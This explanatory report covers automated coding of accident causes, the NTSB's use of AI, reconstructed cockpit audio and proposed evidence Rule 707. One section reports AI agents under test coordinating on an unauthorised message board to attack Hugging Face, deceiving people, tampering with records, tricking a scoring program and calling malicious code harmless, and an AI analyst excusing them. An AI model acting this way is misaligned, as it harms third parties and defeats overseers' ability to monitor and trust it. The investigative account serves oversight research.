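Only the second has learned anything about intersections, and kappa can show this difference but accuracy can't. However, kappa does not show which coder is right, and two people who make the same mistakes will have a high kappa.

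### When the labels and the experts disagree

Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, tested whether models could tell from a police narrative if a crash was at an intersection, which is a simpler question than what caused it. They used 94,367 narratives, averaging 38 words, that Iowa police had written about crashes in 2019 and 2020. The reference labels came from a coded field in the same crash reports.

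They compared five specialised models, which convert a narrative into a list of numbers and use it to predict the label. Four were based on BERT, an early language model, and the fifth on Universal Sentence Encoder. Four experts, each with at least five years' experience of crash analysis, then independently classified 50 of the narratives. Four large language models classified the same 50 from written instructions, with no training on crash reports.

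| Model | Accuracy against the database labels | Agreement with the experts | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence version | 83.0% | 81.6% | 0.41 |
| BERT, word version | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.44 |
| BERT with GloVe | 81.6% | 85.7% | 0.49 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 81.4% | 89.8% | 0.67 |
| BERT, zero-shot version | 58.4% | 89.8% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus | 79.0% | 93.9% | 0.81 |
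| Llama 3 | 77.4% | 91.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 76.8% | 90.7% | 0.72 |

Every language model agreed with the experts more than any specialised model did, although four of the specialised models scored higher against the database labels. Bhagat and colleagues call this an inverse relationship between accuracy and expert agreement. This relationship holds fairly well among the specialised models but not among the language models, where the two more accurate ones also agreed more with the experts.

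A likely explanation is that the database labels were based on slightly different criteria from the experts'. In one narrative, a car slowing for a right turn was hit from behind and pushed into the intersection. The sentence version of BERT labelled this an intersection crash with a probability of 93%, relying heavily on the word "intersection". All the experts disagreed, and one explained that the point of impact counts, not where the vehicles end up. The language models were instructed to consider only the crash location and to ignore movement before or after it. This is nearly the experts' rule, so some of the language models' advantage may come from the instructions rather than better reasoning.

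The experts' rule for what counts as an intersection crash is hard to determine. They did include one in which a car waiting at a stoplight was hit from behind.

Individually, the experts matched the database labels on only 49 to 67% of the narratives, and they also disagreed with one another. The paper gives the kappa between experts as 0.25 in one place and 0.58 in another, without explaining the difference. Alongside the lower figure, it reports that pairs of experts agreed on about 62.5% of narratives. If that is right, no model could match the four individual experts more than about 81% of the time on average, even if it always chose the majority answer. Claude's 94% presumably measures agreement with some combined expert answer, which hides how much the experts differed.

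The sample is also small, so the gap between the sentence version of BERT (81.6%) and Universal Sentence Encoder (89.8%) comes from about four narratives. This makes the study weak evidence for how the models rank, though it is still good evidence that a model can do well against database labels and disagree with specialists.

### Training a model to assign HFACS codes

In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small version of Llama 3.1 to code general aviation accidents, which mostly involve private flights. The narratives came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident database and covered 2008 to 2024. The model could assign any combination of ten codes, all from the two lower levels of HFACS.

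They left out supervision and organisation, arguing that private flights rarely involve organisational factors. But *Cause Analysis of Unsafe Acts of Pilots in General Aviation Accidents*, which examined 109 accidents in China, concluded that flawed decisions by organisations had played key roles. A program that has no code for such decisions will count none, whatever the reports contain, so it could not have found the fine in the invented example.

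The training set had 100 narratives for each code. Where there were too few real ones, GPT-5 wrote fictional accidents to make up the number. The model then learned by reinforcement, which means that it tried different answers and training made the better ones more likely. For each narrative it wrote six answers, and each answer earned points:

- 2 points for exactly the right set of codes.
- For part of the right set, 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of the right codes that it found.
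- 0.25 for following the required format.
- Minus 0.25 for every code that does not exist in HFACS.
- Up to 0.5 for its reasoning, as judged by another language model.

The training program subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Training made answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the correct set had two codes and the model found one, its answer earned partial credit of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Adding a wrong but genuine HFACS code to that answer did not lower its score.

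| Model | Exactly the right codes | At least one right code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 4% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 after training | 18% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% |

After training, the model got the full set of codes right more than four times as often as before, and it beat two larger commercial models on 100 test reports. Its 88% score overstates how ready it is for unsupervised use, because the test is very easy. A program that listed all ten codes for every accident would score 100%. About half the codes the trained model assigned were not in the reference set.

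The exact-match score has the opposite problem: investigators A and B would score zero against each other, although both are competent. Ahmadi and colleagues say that human experts can manage this kind of coding, but do not report how often two experts choose the same set. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 18% is poor or not far below what people achieve.

The reference codes came from a dataset that Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built for *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning*. Ahmadi and colleagues do not identify who did the coding or say whether anyone checked it. If one person coded everything, a model could raise its score by learning that person's habits.

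### Nine questions about a nuclear plant error

A classification that shows its steps is more useful to a reviewer. The Chinese nuclear industry has a nine-step guideline for diagnosing human error, and *G-SHARE* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns it into nine questions for a language model. They include whether the act was intentional, whether a procedure existed and whether it was correct. Fixed rules convert the answers into one of seven categories. For example, if the procedure existed and was correct, the diagnosis is usually a violation by the worker. A final stage corrects any diagnosis that contradicts the answers.

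One expert with more than 15 years' experience labelled 30 of the study's 266 reports, selected to include difficult cases. With the best set of instructions, the program classified 83.3% correctly, compared with 56.7% when the same language model chose a category in a single step. But 23 of the 30 reports were violations, so always answering "violation" would have scored 76.7%, two reports fewer than the program. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is about 0.45 when calculated from the paper's tables.

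The errors all matter for safety. The program missed all three cases in which the expert had blamed management. In two of them, it blamed the worker because it judged the procedure correct, while the expert had found it defective. Across all 266 reports, it diagnosed 262 violations. A manager who read those totals would conclude that the plants' procedures were almost never at fault.

Most of the reports are between 30 and 120 Chinese characters long, which leaves little room to discuss a procedure's quality. In the paper's example diagnosis, a procedure is judged correct because no defect had been identified. That is a weak reason when the report is a short summary whose writer may never have looked for a defect.

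The nine answers help a reviewer find such a mistake. Someone who knows that the procedure was out of date can correct that answer and see the diagnosis change. The repair stage can't correct it, because it only makes the answers fit together, and a false answer about the procedure can still lead to a consistent but wrong diagnosis. With an earlier set of instructions, 86.7% of the diagnoses broke the rules, and repairing them raised accuracy from 3.3% to 50%. People also find the steps hard to follow. In four of the 30 reference cases, the expert's answers contradicted the expert's own diagnosis, and Xiao and colleagues changed the answers to match the diagnosis.

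### The investigator's theory in the report

The sentences "The pilot failed to maintain airspeed" and "Airspeed fell to 52 knots in the turn" may describe the same recording, but only the first blames the pilot. A program that reads the first sentence and chooses "unsafe act" has recovered the investigator's opinion of the cause, which may be wrong. If the investigator overlooked a faulty airspeed indicator, neither the report nor the reference label will mention it, and the program will be scored as correct when it repeats the error.

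Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tried to remove these clues. They point out that experts write reports after reaching a conclusion, so a model that reads the finished text may only restate the answer. Their benchmark, HypoArena, asks models to suggest explanations worth investigating. It has 988 cases from six fields, including 103 from reports by the NTSB and the US Chemical Safety Board. For each accident, a language model rewrote the report as a factual record that kept the timeline, instrument readings, maintenance history and anomalies, but left out the conclusions and phrases such as "contributed to".

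Even this record may reveal the answer. Investigators who suspect a valve will take it apart, trace its maintenance history and write several pages about it. A rewrite that deletes the sentence blaming the valve but keeps those pages still shows where the investigators looked. On the first day of a real inquiry, nobody knows which part will need such close study.

Another language model scored the explanations by comparing two lists at a time and choosing the better one, using criteria such as grounding in the facts, breadth and usefulness. The scores do not measure whether a model found the true cause. On the safety cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and a list drawn from the original report came second. When Zhong and colleagues used a different judge, the list from the report fell to fourth. The two judges agreed on about 66% of comparisons in this field. Human experts checked the first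 judge's rankings in biomedicine, finance and social science, but not in safety.

This is reasonable evidence that a model can suggest useful lines of inquiry for investigators to test. Mascia and colleagues designed a program for similar exploratory work. It generates hazard scenarios for an analyst to consider and links each to the most similar past reports. It also gives each scenario a plausibility score based on whether its factors have occurred together before with the same outcome. They make clear that the score is not a probability. A new kind of failure would score badly because no earlier report contains it.

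Another way to limit the clues is to give the model only people's early statements. Liu and colleagues had language models infer human errors from witness narratives, and *Show the Way* did similar work with 2,250 NTSB reports on general aviation. This is closer to how an investigator would use such a tool. But witnesses also have theories about the cause, and a passenger can't describe a crack inside an engine.

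An agency could test how much a report's wording affects the cause code a program assigns. Two investigators with different theories of the accident would each write up the same facts, and the program would code both reports. If the codes differed, the program's coding would depend on the investigator's theory.

### Counting causes and judging one accident

None of these scores would justify letting a program identify the cause of an accident on its own. An agency could still use a program to count causes across thousands of reports, because it can measure the program's errors and correct the total.

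Suppose a program reads 10,000 reports and marks 1,500 of them as involving fatigue. Analysts check a random sample and find that the program detects 80% of the fatigue cases and wrongly marks 5% of the others. The true share is then

(marked share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 13.3%,

or about 1,330 reports. The program marked 170 too many, and the correction removes them from the total.

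A corrected total doesn't identify which reports involve fatigue. Of the 1,500 reports the program marked, about 1,070 involve fatigue and 430 do not, so each mark has a 29% chance of being wrong. The program also missed about 270 real cases. An investigator who wants to know whether fatigue caused a particular crash gets little help from the total and has to examine the evidence.

The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. If investigators start asking every pilot about sleep, the reports will mention it more often and the program may detect 90% of the fatigue cases. It would then mark about 1,630 reports, and the old correction would adjust that to 1,510. Fatigue would seem to have risen by 13%, even though only the questions had changed. An agency should therefore remeasure the error rates every year and whenever it changes the program or the reporting form.

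The precision of the correction also depends on the size of the sample. If analysts found only 100 fatigue cases in it, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88%, and the corrected total anywhere from about 1,200 to 1,500. No formula can correct the count for a category that the program never uses. The nuclear program labelled none of the 266 reports a management deficiency, so analysts would have to estimate that share from their own sample.

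There is a good case for automation within these limits, because a program's consistency makes it easier to compare totals from different years. The program assigns each code on its own, but people have tested the total that the agency publishes. Newer models will probably make fewer errors than those in these studies, which would make the corrections smaller. But newer models would not settle which code is right when experts disagree.

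### A coding system that people can check

An agency could start with a random sample of 500 reports. Two analysts would code each one without seeing the program's codes or each other's. At 15 minutes a report, this would take them 250 hours in total. Kappa for each category would show whether people can apply it consistently. If the analysts can't agree on which landings are skill-based errors and which are decision errors, merging the two categories may be better than training a program to imitate one analyst.

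A cause that appears in one report in 100 will turn up only about five times in such a sample. The analysts should therefore read extra reports that seem likely to involve the rare causes, and give those reports less weight in the calculation so that they do not inflate the totals.

The program would code the remaining reports but leave those where its confidence is low to people. If it coded all 10,000 reports, it might get 1,500 wrong. Suppose instead that it sets aside the 2,000 with the lowest confidence, and that it would have miscoded 800 of them. The 8,000 it codes then contain 700 errors, which raises its accuracy from 85% to about 91%. People would need about 330 hours to code the other 2,000 at ten minutes each. The program should also have a "not stated" option, which would have suited many of the nuclear reports that did not discuss the procedure.

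Abstention will miss errors to which the program assigns a high probability, like the 93% for the car pushed into the intersection. Running several models and abstaining when they disagree will also miss some errors, because models can make the same mistake. In the study by Bhagat and colleagues, pairs of language models gave the same answer 94.3% of the time. The random sample must therefore include reports that the program classified with high probability.

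When the program and the analysts disagree, a third person should review both codes and the passages supporting them, without knowing which code came from the program. If the program misread the report, the disagreement counts towards its error rate. If an analyst misread it, the agency corrects the reference code. If the report lacks the necessary fact, the right code is "unknown". Like an expert witness who uses a chatbot, the agency should also record the model's version and instructions so that it can repeat the test later.

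Some disagreements will show that the coding manual is unclear. For instance, the manual may not specify whether a car hit from behind while waiting at a stoplight was at the intersection. Once the agency chooses a rule, it should apply that rule to older reports too. If it changes the rule only for new reports, some crashes will seem to have moved away from intersections that year.

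## Automated analysis in official accident investigations

Those programs code causes from reports written at the end of an official investigation. By then, investigators have transcribed recordings, plotted flight data and decided what the evidence shows. Software could take over part of any of these jobs.

The main American example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transport, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) seeks funding for 445 full-time staff, so labour-saving tools are appealing.

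### Facts, analysis and probable cause

The NTSB publishes its facts and its conclusions in separate documents. Its *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026), which describes how the agency handles public records, explains that an accident's public docket holds factual reports and the evidence investigators consider. The accident report adds the analysis, conclusions, probable cause and safety recommendations. In the previous section's example, the recorded airspeed belongs in a factual report and the pilot's failure to maintain airspeed in the probable cause.

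Different people are responsible for each part of an NTSB investigation. The specialist in charge of one subject, such as the engines or the recorders, signs the factual report on it. Staff then draft the analysis. In a major case, the Board's members, whom the president appoints, discuss the draft in public and vote on it. *An Unofficial Transcript of the Jan. 27, 2026 NTSB Board Meeting Presentations* records that members and staff had not met to discuss that case's draft before the meeting. In most smaller cases, a senior official decides the cause on the Board's behalf.

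Some factual statements still require interpretation. For example, "takeoff power", an order to apply thrust, sounds almost the same as "take off power", an order to reduce it. If a captain gave one of these orders, speech-recognition software would transcribe the words as one or the other, and Board members who read the transcript months later would not know that the captain might have said something else.

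| Possible tool | Where its output would go | An error that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription of cockpit recordings | Factual report | A wrong word that makes sense |
| Screening of flight data | Factual report | A faulty sensor that gives normal readings |
| Analysis of wreckage photographs | Factual report | An old crack labelled as crash damage |
| Search of past cases | Analysis | A similar accident coded under another cause |
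| Drafting by a language model | Analysis and probable cause | A missing qualification |

The first three tools seem more modest but may be riskier. Board members expect to argue about a conclusion but will probably accept a transcript as settled. The NTSB currently analyses cockpit audio and prepares its transcripts in soundproofed rooms at its headquarters, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). If it adopted transcription software, an investigator could transcribe the critical passages before seeing the software's version, and the factual report could print both versions where they differed.

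Searching past cases is already routine. Anyone can use CAROL, the NTSB's online search tool, to find earlier accidents by the factors the Board decided had contributed to them. Safety+Health reports that the agency redesigned the tool in June 2026. These searches depend on how coders classified each accident, so an investigator looking for fatigue will miss any accident whose coder chose "decision error" and left out the pilot's lack of sleep.

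### What the Board says it uses

In September 2024 the NTSB (2024) told the White House budget office that it had no reportable uses of artificial intelligence. It had also restricted generative AI because of "significant reliability and appropriateness risks" in its work. That year its chief information officer, Michael Anthony, told Federal News Network that the agency was exploring AI to remove personal details from old microfiche records and to search its files.

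By 2026 the NTSB was testing a commercial AI program that helps staff review and redact documents before releasing them to the public. It is the only AI in use that the agency describes in its plans and records report, and it does not analyse accidents. The agency says the program has saved staff time and improved response times, but is still working out how to measure the benefit. The backlog of requests grew in the 2025 fiscal year, and the average response time for simple requests did not improve. The agency blamed the backlog on staff cuts, complex requests and technical problems, any of which could have outweighed the time the program saved.

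An agency with no reportable AI may still use automation. The federal definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a program that flags every descent faster than a fixed limit would not count. It also leaves out AI built into common commercial products, so an agency might not have to list an investigator's use of a word processor's summary feature on witness statements.

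The programs in the previous section that assigned HFACS codes or suggested explanations were research projects, and most used reports that agencies had already published. They are examples of what the NTSB could try rather than of its current practice. Another American safety board, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), is at a similar stage, though it oversees defence nuclear sites and does not investigate transport accidents. Its *AI Use Case Annual Inventory* (2025) reports no uses that meet the federal reporting rules but says the board is trying to buy AI software for the whole agency.

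### Who approves a tool

In its next plan, the NTSB (2025) set out how it would approve uses of AI. Staff propose a use to a data team, which passes it to the agency's senior data, technology and AI officials and to a governance body. These officials must review every system before deployment. The agency also requires testing, a security and privacy assessment, and a legal review, and it must immediately suspend any system that breaks the rules.

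Federal policy reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, health and safety. The NTSB's reviewers must also consider whether a system would influence the conclusions of an investigation or affect safety recommendations, and a machine-made transcript could do both. These additional criteria make it harder to argue that a transcript is not high-impact because it is only one piece of evidence among many, and so never the principal basis for a probable cause.

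The NTSB's *Data & Analytics Governance Body Charter* (2026) gives no permanent vote to the offices that investigate aviation, marine, highway and rail accidents. The voting members include the heads of data, AI, technology, finance, personnel and legal affairs, and the chief data officer may invite the investigative offices "as needed". This is a weakness because a finance chief can judge whether a flight-data program is worth its price, but an aviation investigator is more likely to ask how it handles a failed sensor. The agency could require a vote from the office that would use the tool.

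Approving a system does not verify its individual results, and the plan does not set an acceptable error rate or explain how an investigator should test an output. When the agency published the plan, it was still updating its investigation procedures and its guidance on generative AI. It intended to allow administrative uses with oversight and to set safeguards for investigative ones, a looser position than the year before.

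### No blame, and no use in damages suits

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. The practical reason is that investigators need people to talk. A mechanic who fears that a prosecutor will use his statement may not admit that he skipped an inspection, and other mechanics may go on skipping it.

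Section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code supports this separation by barring the use of any part of a Board report on the accident in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply this bar to the report that contains the probable cause. Lawyers may use the factual reports, and investigators may testify about facts but not give opinions on the cause.

Whether a jury can see a program's output may therefore depend on which document contains it. If a language model drafts a sentence in the analysis that blames the pilot, the airline's lawyers can't show it to the jury. But if speech-recognition software mistranscribes the pilot's words as "takeoff power" in a factual report, the lawyers can try to use the error against her. This is another reason to keep a record of any automated step in the factual work, including the original audio and the software's alternative transcriptions.

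The bar can't protect anyone from the practical effects of a wrong finding. Suppose a screening program misses a sticking brake valve, and the Board attributes a runway accident to late braking. Airlines retrain their pilots, and the valve stays in service on 300 aircraft. The Board's report does not make anyone liable, and the Board would probably be immune from a lawsuit over its judgement. The passengers' lawyers might still find the valve, because they have their own experts and a financial reason to look. But a verdict against the manufacturer would not oblige the Board to change its finding.

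Courts offer little help to people who dispute the Board's findings. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the father of a pilot who had died in a crash in Indiana challenged the Board's conclusion that she was at fault. A federal appeals court refused to review it because the Board's report had no legal consequences for anyone. People with a direct interest can ask the Board to reconsider, but they need new evidence or proof of an error. If software contributed to the finding, they could not check it for errors without a record of what it did.

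### The reconstructed cockpit recordings

In May 2026, outsiders used AI on evidence from the NTSB's ongoing investigation of the crash of UPS flight 2976, which had killed 15 people in Louisville, Kentucky, the year before. On the cockpit recording, investigators heard a high-pitched ringing they could not identify. They made spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound, and put them in the public docket.

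Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, pointed out online that someone could probably turn the pictures back into sound. According to Michigan Public, John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, did this in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not post the result, but other people posted theirs.

A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency was at each moment, but not its phase, meaning where each sound wave was in its cycle. A standard way to recover the sound is to guess the phases and improve the guess:

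1. Read the strengths from the colours in the picture and combine them with random phases to make a sound.
2. Make a spectrogram of that sound.
3. Keep its phases, put back the strengths from the published picture, and make a new sound.
4. Repeat until the sound's own spectrogram closely matches the published one.

The method works because a spectrogram measures short, overlapping slices of the recording, so a wrong phase in one slice usually conflicts with the slices next to it. Engineers have used the method since the 1980s, and AI mainly made it available to people who had never studied it. McElhone said a person could have written the code by hand, but much more slowly.

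Federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit recordings. Congress passed the ban after the public heard a recording of a crew joking about flight attendants' dating habits shortly before a 1988 crash. The ban applies to the NTSB and probably does not cover outsiders who reconstruct recordings from published pictures, although FLYING describes these reconstructions as a violation of the law.

The NTSB took its entire docket system offline, which removed public access to the evidence in thousands of investigations. It said in *Docket Status* that it was examining the scope of the problem and possible solutions. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called posts that used the audio "disgusting" and "manipulated", and asked social media companies to remove them. By 30 May the agency had restored most dockets, including the one for the UPS crash, but 41 were still under review.

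The Board made a mistake in what it published, but this does not count against its analysis of the crash. Listeners cannot trace the clips back to the recorder. The picture has limited detail, the program estimates the phases, and software that cleans up speech may add sounds that were not in the recording. Anyone can also edit a clip before posting it. The Board has the original but may not release it for comparison.

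Manley thought the pilots seemed calmer in the reconstructed audio than in the transcript. He may be right, but a reconstruction can easily distort tone of voice. In a lawsuit, a judge can listen to the original recording in private and let the parties hear it under restrictions if they need it for a fair trial, but the public has no way to hear it.

The NTSB could publish only the narrow band of frequencies that contains the ringing, or blank out the moments when someone is speaking. Either option would make it harder for an outside expert to notice a related sound elsewhere in the recording, but that is a smaller loss than closing every docket, including those for accidents with no recording.

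### Sorting 70,000 messages from AI agents

Investigators have begun to study accidents involving AI systems, and some rely on AI far more heavily than the NTSB does. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

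*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources: a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned. The board held 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files because agents had split most files into many pieces. Even if each transcript contained only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, and many were several times longer.

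The investigators sorted the messages in two ways. To sort them by type, they used regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns. For example, a message that began with the board's usual prefix and the word "ASK" counted as a question or request. AI agents wrote most of the patterns. The investigators checked samples of the messages that each pattern had included or left out, but did not have time to inspect every pattern in detail. The patterns left 81,751 entries uncategorised, mostly what looked like stray pieces of files.

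The investigators had to use a message's context to learn which project it belonged to. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in sections, picked out the most important messages that each agent had written or read, and summarised them. An AI agent drew up a list of 56 kinds of work, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of them. The investigators did not have time to check exactly what context Terra had received. They merged two broad groups, tampering with records and tricking the test's scoring program, after finding that Terra could not reliably tell them apart.

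Sol also searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. It explained each example and rated its importance from 1 to 5. People read many messages and excerpts from transcripts, but mostly those the AI had chosen. Such a check can catch false alarms but will rarely reveal something the AI overlooked. The search for successfully faked records found 96 transcripts but missed at least one case the investigators already knew about.

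Their better checks used random samples or known answers. In one, an AI agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to the agents that had sent them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a figure of about 95%. In another, they compared 20 of their estimated times with correct ones from OpenAI and found the estimates accurate to within a few minutes. They gave no such error rate for the message labels, so the charts of what the agents were working on are less trustworthy than the timeline.

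The AI analysts also made errors of judgement. One agent in the attack had described a malicious code change as harmless, and the AI analyst that reviewed this did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". Semafor explains that this "board" was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so much on AI.

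Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed. In an air accident inquiry, an airline's staff may help establish the facts, but the airline would not decide which of its pilots' actions deserved attention. Running the same searches with another company's model would have reduced this problem but would have given a competitor access to OpenAI's confidential records.

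The investigation was less independent than an NTSB inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied the records and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their conclusions, but admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about the text. They also had no authority to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. In NTSB terms, they produced facts and some analysis but no probable cause. METR has called for independent investigations into the cause, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

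## Computer conclusions in court without an expert witness

The investigators who studied the attack on Hugging Face could explain how their AI models had sorted the agents' messages and where the sorting had gone wrong. It is unclear whether any rule in American courts would require anyone to explain the same charts if the person offering them as evidence had only run the program.

### The gap in Rule 702

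Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, and judges seem able to apply it. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer finished a report on a wood-splitting tool and then asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The judge admitted his testimony because it rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a judge excluded an expert's declaration after learning that an AI tool had supplied fabricated citations. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, discusses both cases in its agenda papers.

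In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), who chairs the committee, writes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply if, instead of calling an expert, a lawyer submits a computer's output with a written certificate or calls someone who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works.

That evidence must still be authenticated, which means a party must show that an item is what the party claims it is. For the output of a computer process, this can include showing that the process gives accurate results. The standard is low, because the judge only has to find that a reasonable juror could think the process accurate, whereas Rule 702 requires the judge to find that the method is more likely than not reliable. If a judge thinks a program is probably unreliable but accepts that a reasonable person could disagree, the judge would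 have to exclude an expert's opinion based on it, yet could admit the same result from a technician.

In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail was not reaching her tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by mailing it to her brother. She then mailed it to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. A federal appeals court accepted her test as sufficient foundation for the tracking evidence, although she could not explain how the device worked. The tag's location was probably accurate, but the same reasoning would let an officer vouch for a face recognition program after trying it once on a colleague's photograph.

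The judge in *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case, was stricter. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted and decrypted, with only a general certificate that the files came from a police storage device. The defence's experts thought AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without further evidence of their accuracy. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, thought it risky to depend on rulings like this, because the authentication rules are not really about reliability.

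### Why hearsay and confrontation fit poorly

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said out of court to prove that it was true. The Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses extends to out-of-court statements that are "testimonial", which roughly means that someone made them to help prove a case. John Wakefield invoked this right against the DNA program TrueAllele.

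Both protections work by bringing the speaker to court. If a neighbour says she saw the defendant run from a shop, a lawyer can ask her how far away she was, whether it was dark and whether she dislikes him. These questions do not apply to a face recognition program. Its errors are more likely to come from unrepresentative training photographs, a low match threshold or a blurred image, and the way to find these faults is to test the program and inspect what went into it.

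The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by a person. Furman also doubts that the hearsay rule would help, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. New York's highest court said much the same when it rejected Wakefield's claim, but the developer had testified in that case.

The Supreme Court strengthened the right to confront human analysts in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). One analyst had tested suspected drugs, and a second testified about the results using her notes. Arizona's courts allowed this because they thought the notes merely explained the basis of the second analyst's opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed. The notes supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was asking the jury to believe the absent analyst. If her notes were testimonial, which the Court left to Arizona's courts to decide, the defendant had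 a right to question her. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether an expert may rely on such notes without revealing them to the jury, though most have held that the expert may not.

*Smith* covers only the human part of a computer-assisted result. If a technician writes that she cropped the image and chose the fourth candidate, those are her statements, and she may have to testify about them. The program's similarity score is not a person's statement, so a laboratory that replaced an analyst with a program could face fewer objections in court, even if the program was less accurate.

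### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish a draft of a new rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness to meet Rule 702 if the same conclusion would be expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

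The committee received more than 70 comments on its proposals that year, 59 of them on Rule 707. Three commenters supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

Some opponents thought the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Capra called this a misconception, because the rule would add a test where there was none. But the critics had a point about the wording, because the text set out what a lawyer without an expert had to prove, while the warning that this would be difficult and sometimes impossible appeared only in the accompanying note.

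In May 2026 the committee considered three ways to fix this. The strictest required an expert both to establish reliability before trial and to testify in front of the jury. Another required an expert only to establish reliability. Members preferred the most flexible of the three, which makes these changes:

- The rule applies to "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.
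- The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof.
- The party must give reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.
- The exemption for simple instruments disappears. Judges can instead exempt facts that are beyond reasonable dispute, such as a distance on Google Maps.

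Under the new note, judges should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone could reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it has a low error rate.

### One face match under each version

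Suppose a prosecutor wants to use a facial recognition match against a man accused of robbing a pharmacy. Her only witness on the match is a police technician, who uploaded a still from the security video and got back the defendant's photograph with a score of 96%. He has used the program for three years but can't say how it compares faces or how often it is wrong.

| | Authentication rules alone | Rule 707 as published in 2025 | Rule 707 as redrafted in 2026 |
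|---|---|---|---|
| What the prosecutor must show | A reasonable juror could find the program accurate | The match more likely than not meets Rule 702's standards | The same as in 2025 |
| Who or what can show it | The technician, or a certificate | Any adequate proof, though the note expects this to be hard without an expert | Ordinarily an expert |
| Notice to the defence | Whatever the general rules of procedure require | The same notice as for expert reports, according to the note | Reasonable notice, or the match is inadmissible |
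| Who must testify to the jury | Possibly only the technician | Possibly only the technician | Possibly only the technician |

Under the authentication rules, the technician might get the match admitted by testifying that the program has worked well for him. The published version would require evidence that the program works on images like this one. The technician could not provide such evidence, but the prosecutor could submit the vendor's test results and argue that they were enough. The redraft would normally require an expert. If that expert appeared at a pretrial hearing, the defence could ask the expert how many other faces the search had returned.

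Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked with the committee on the rule, assumed that the word "provide" would let the expert submit a written statement instead of testifying. The redraft also does not require the expert to appear at trial, so the jurors might hear only from the technician. The note suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, but this general warning would not help them decide whether this match was wrong.

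Neither version affects what the police do before trial, and nor does Rule 702. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a false face match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. Capra cites the case as an example of the problem Rule 707 would address, but the rule would not have prevented the arrest.

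### Is the problem here yet?

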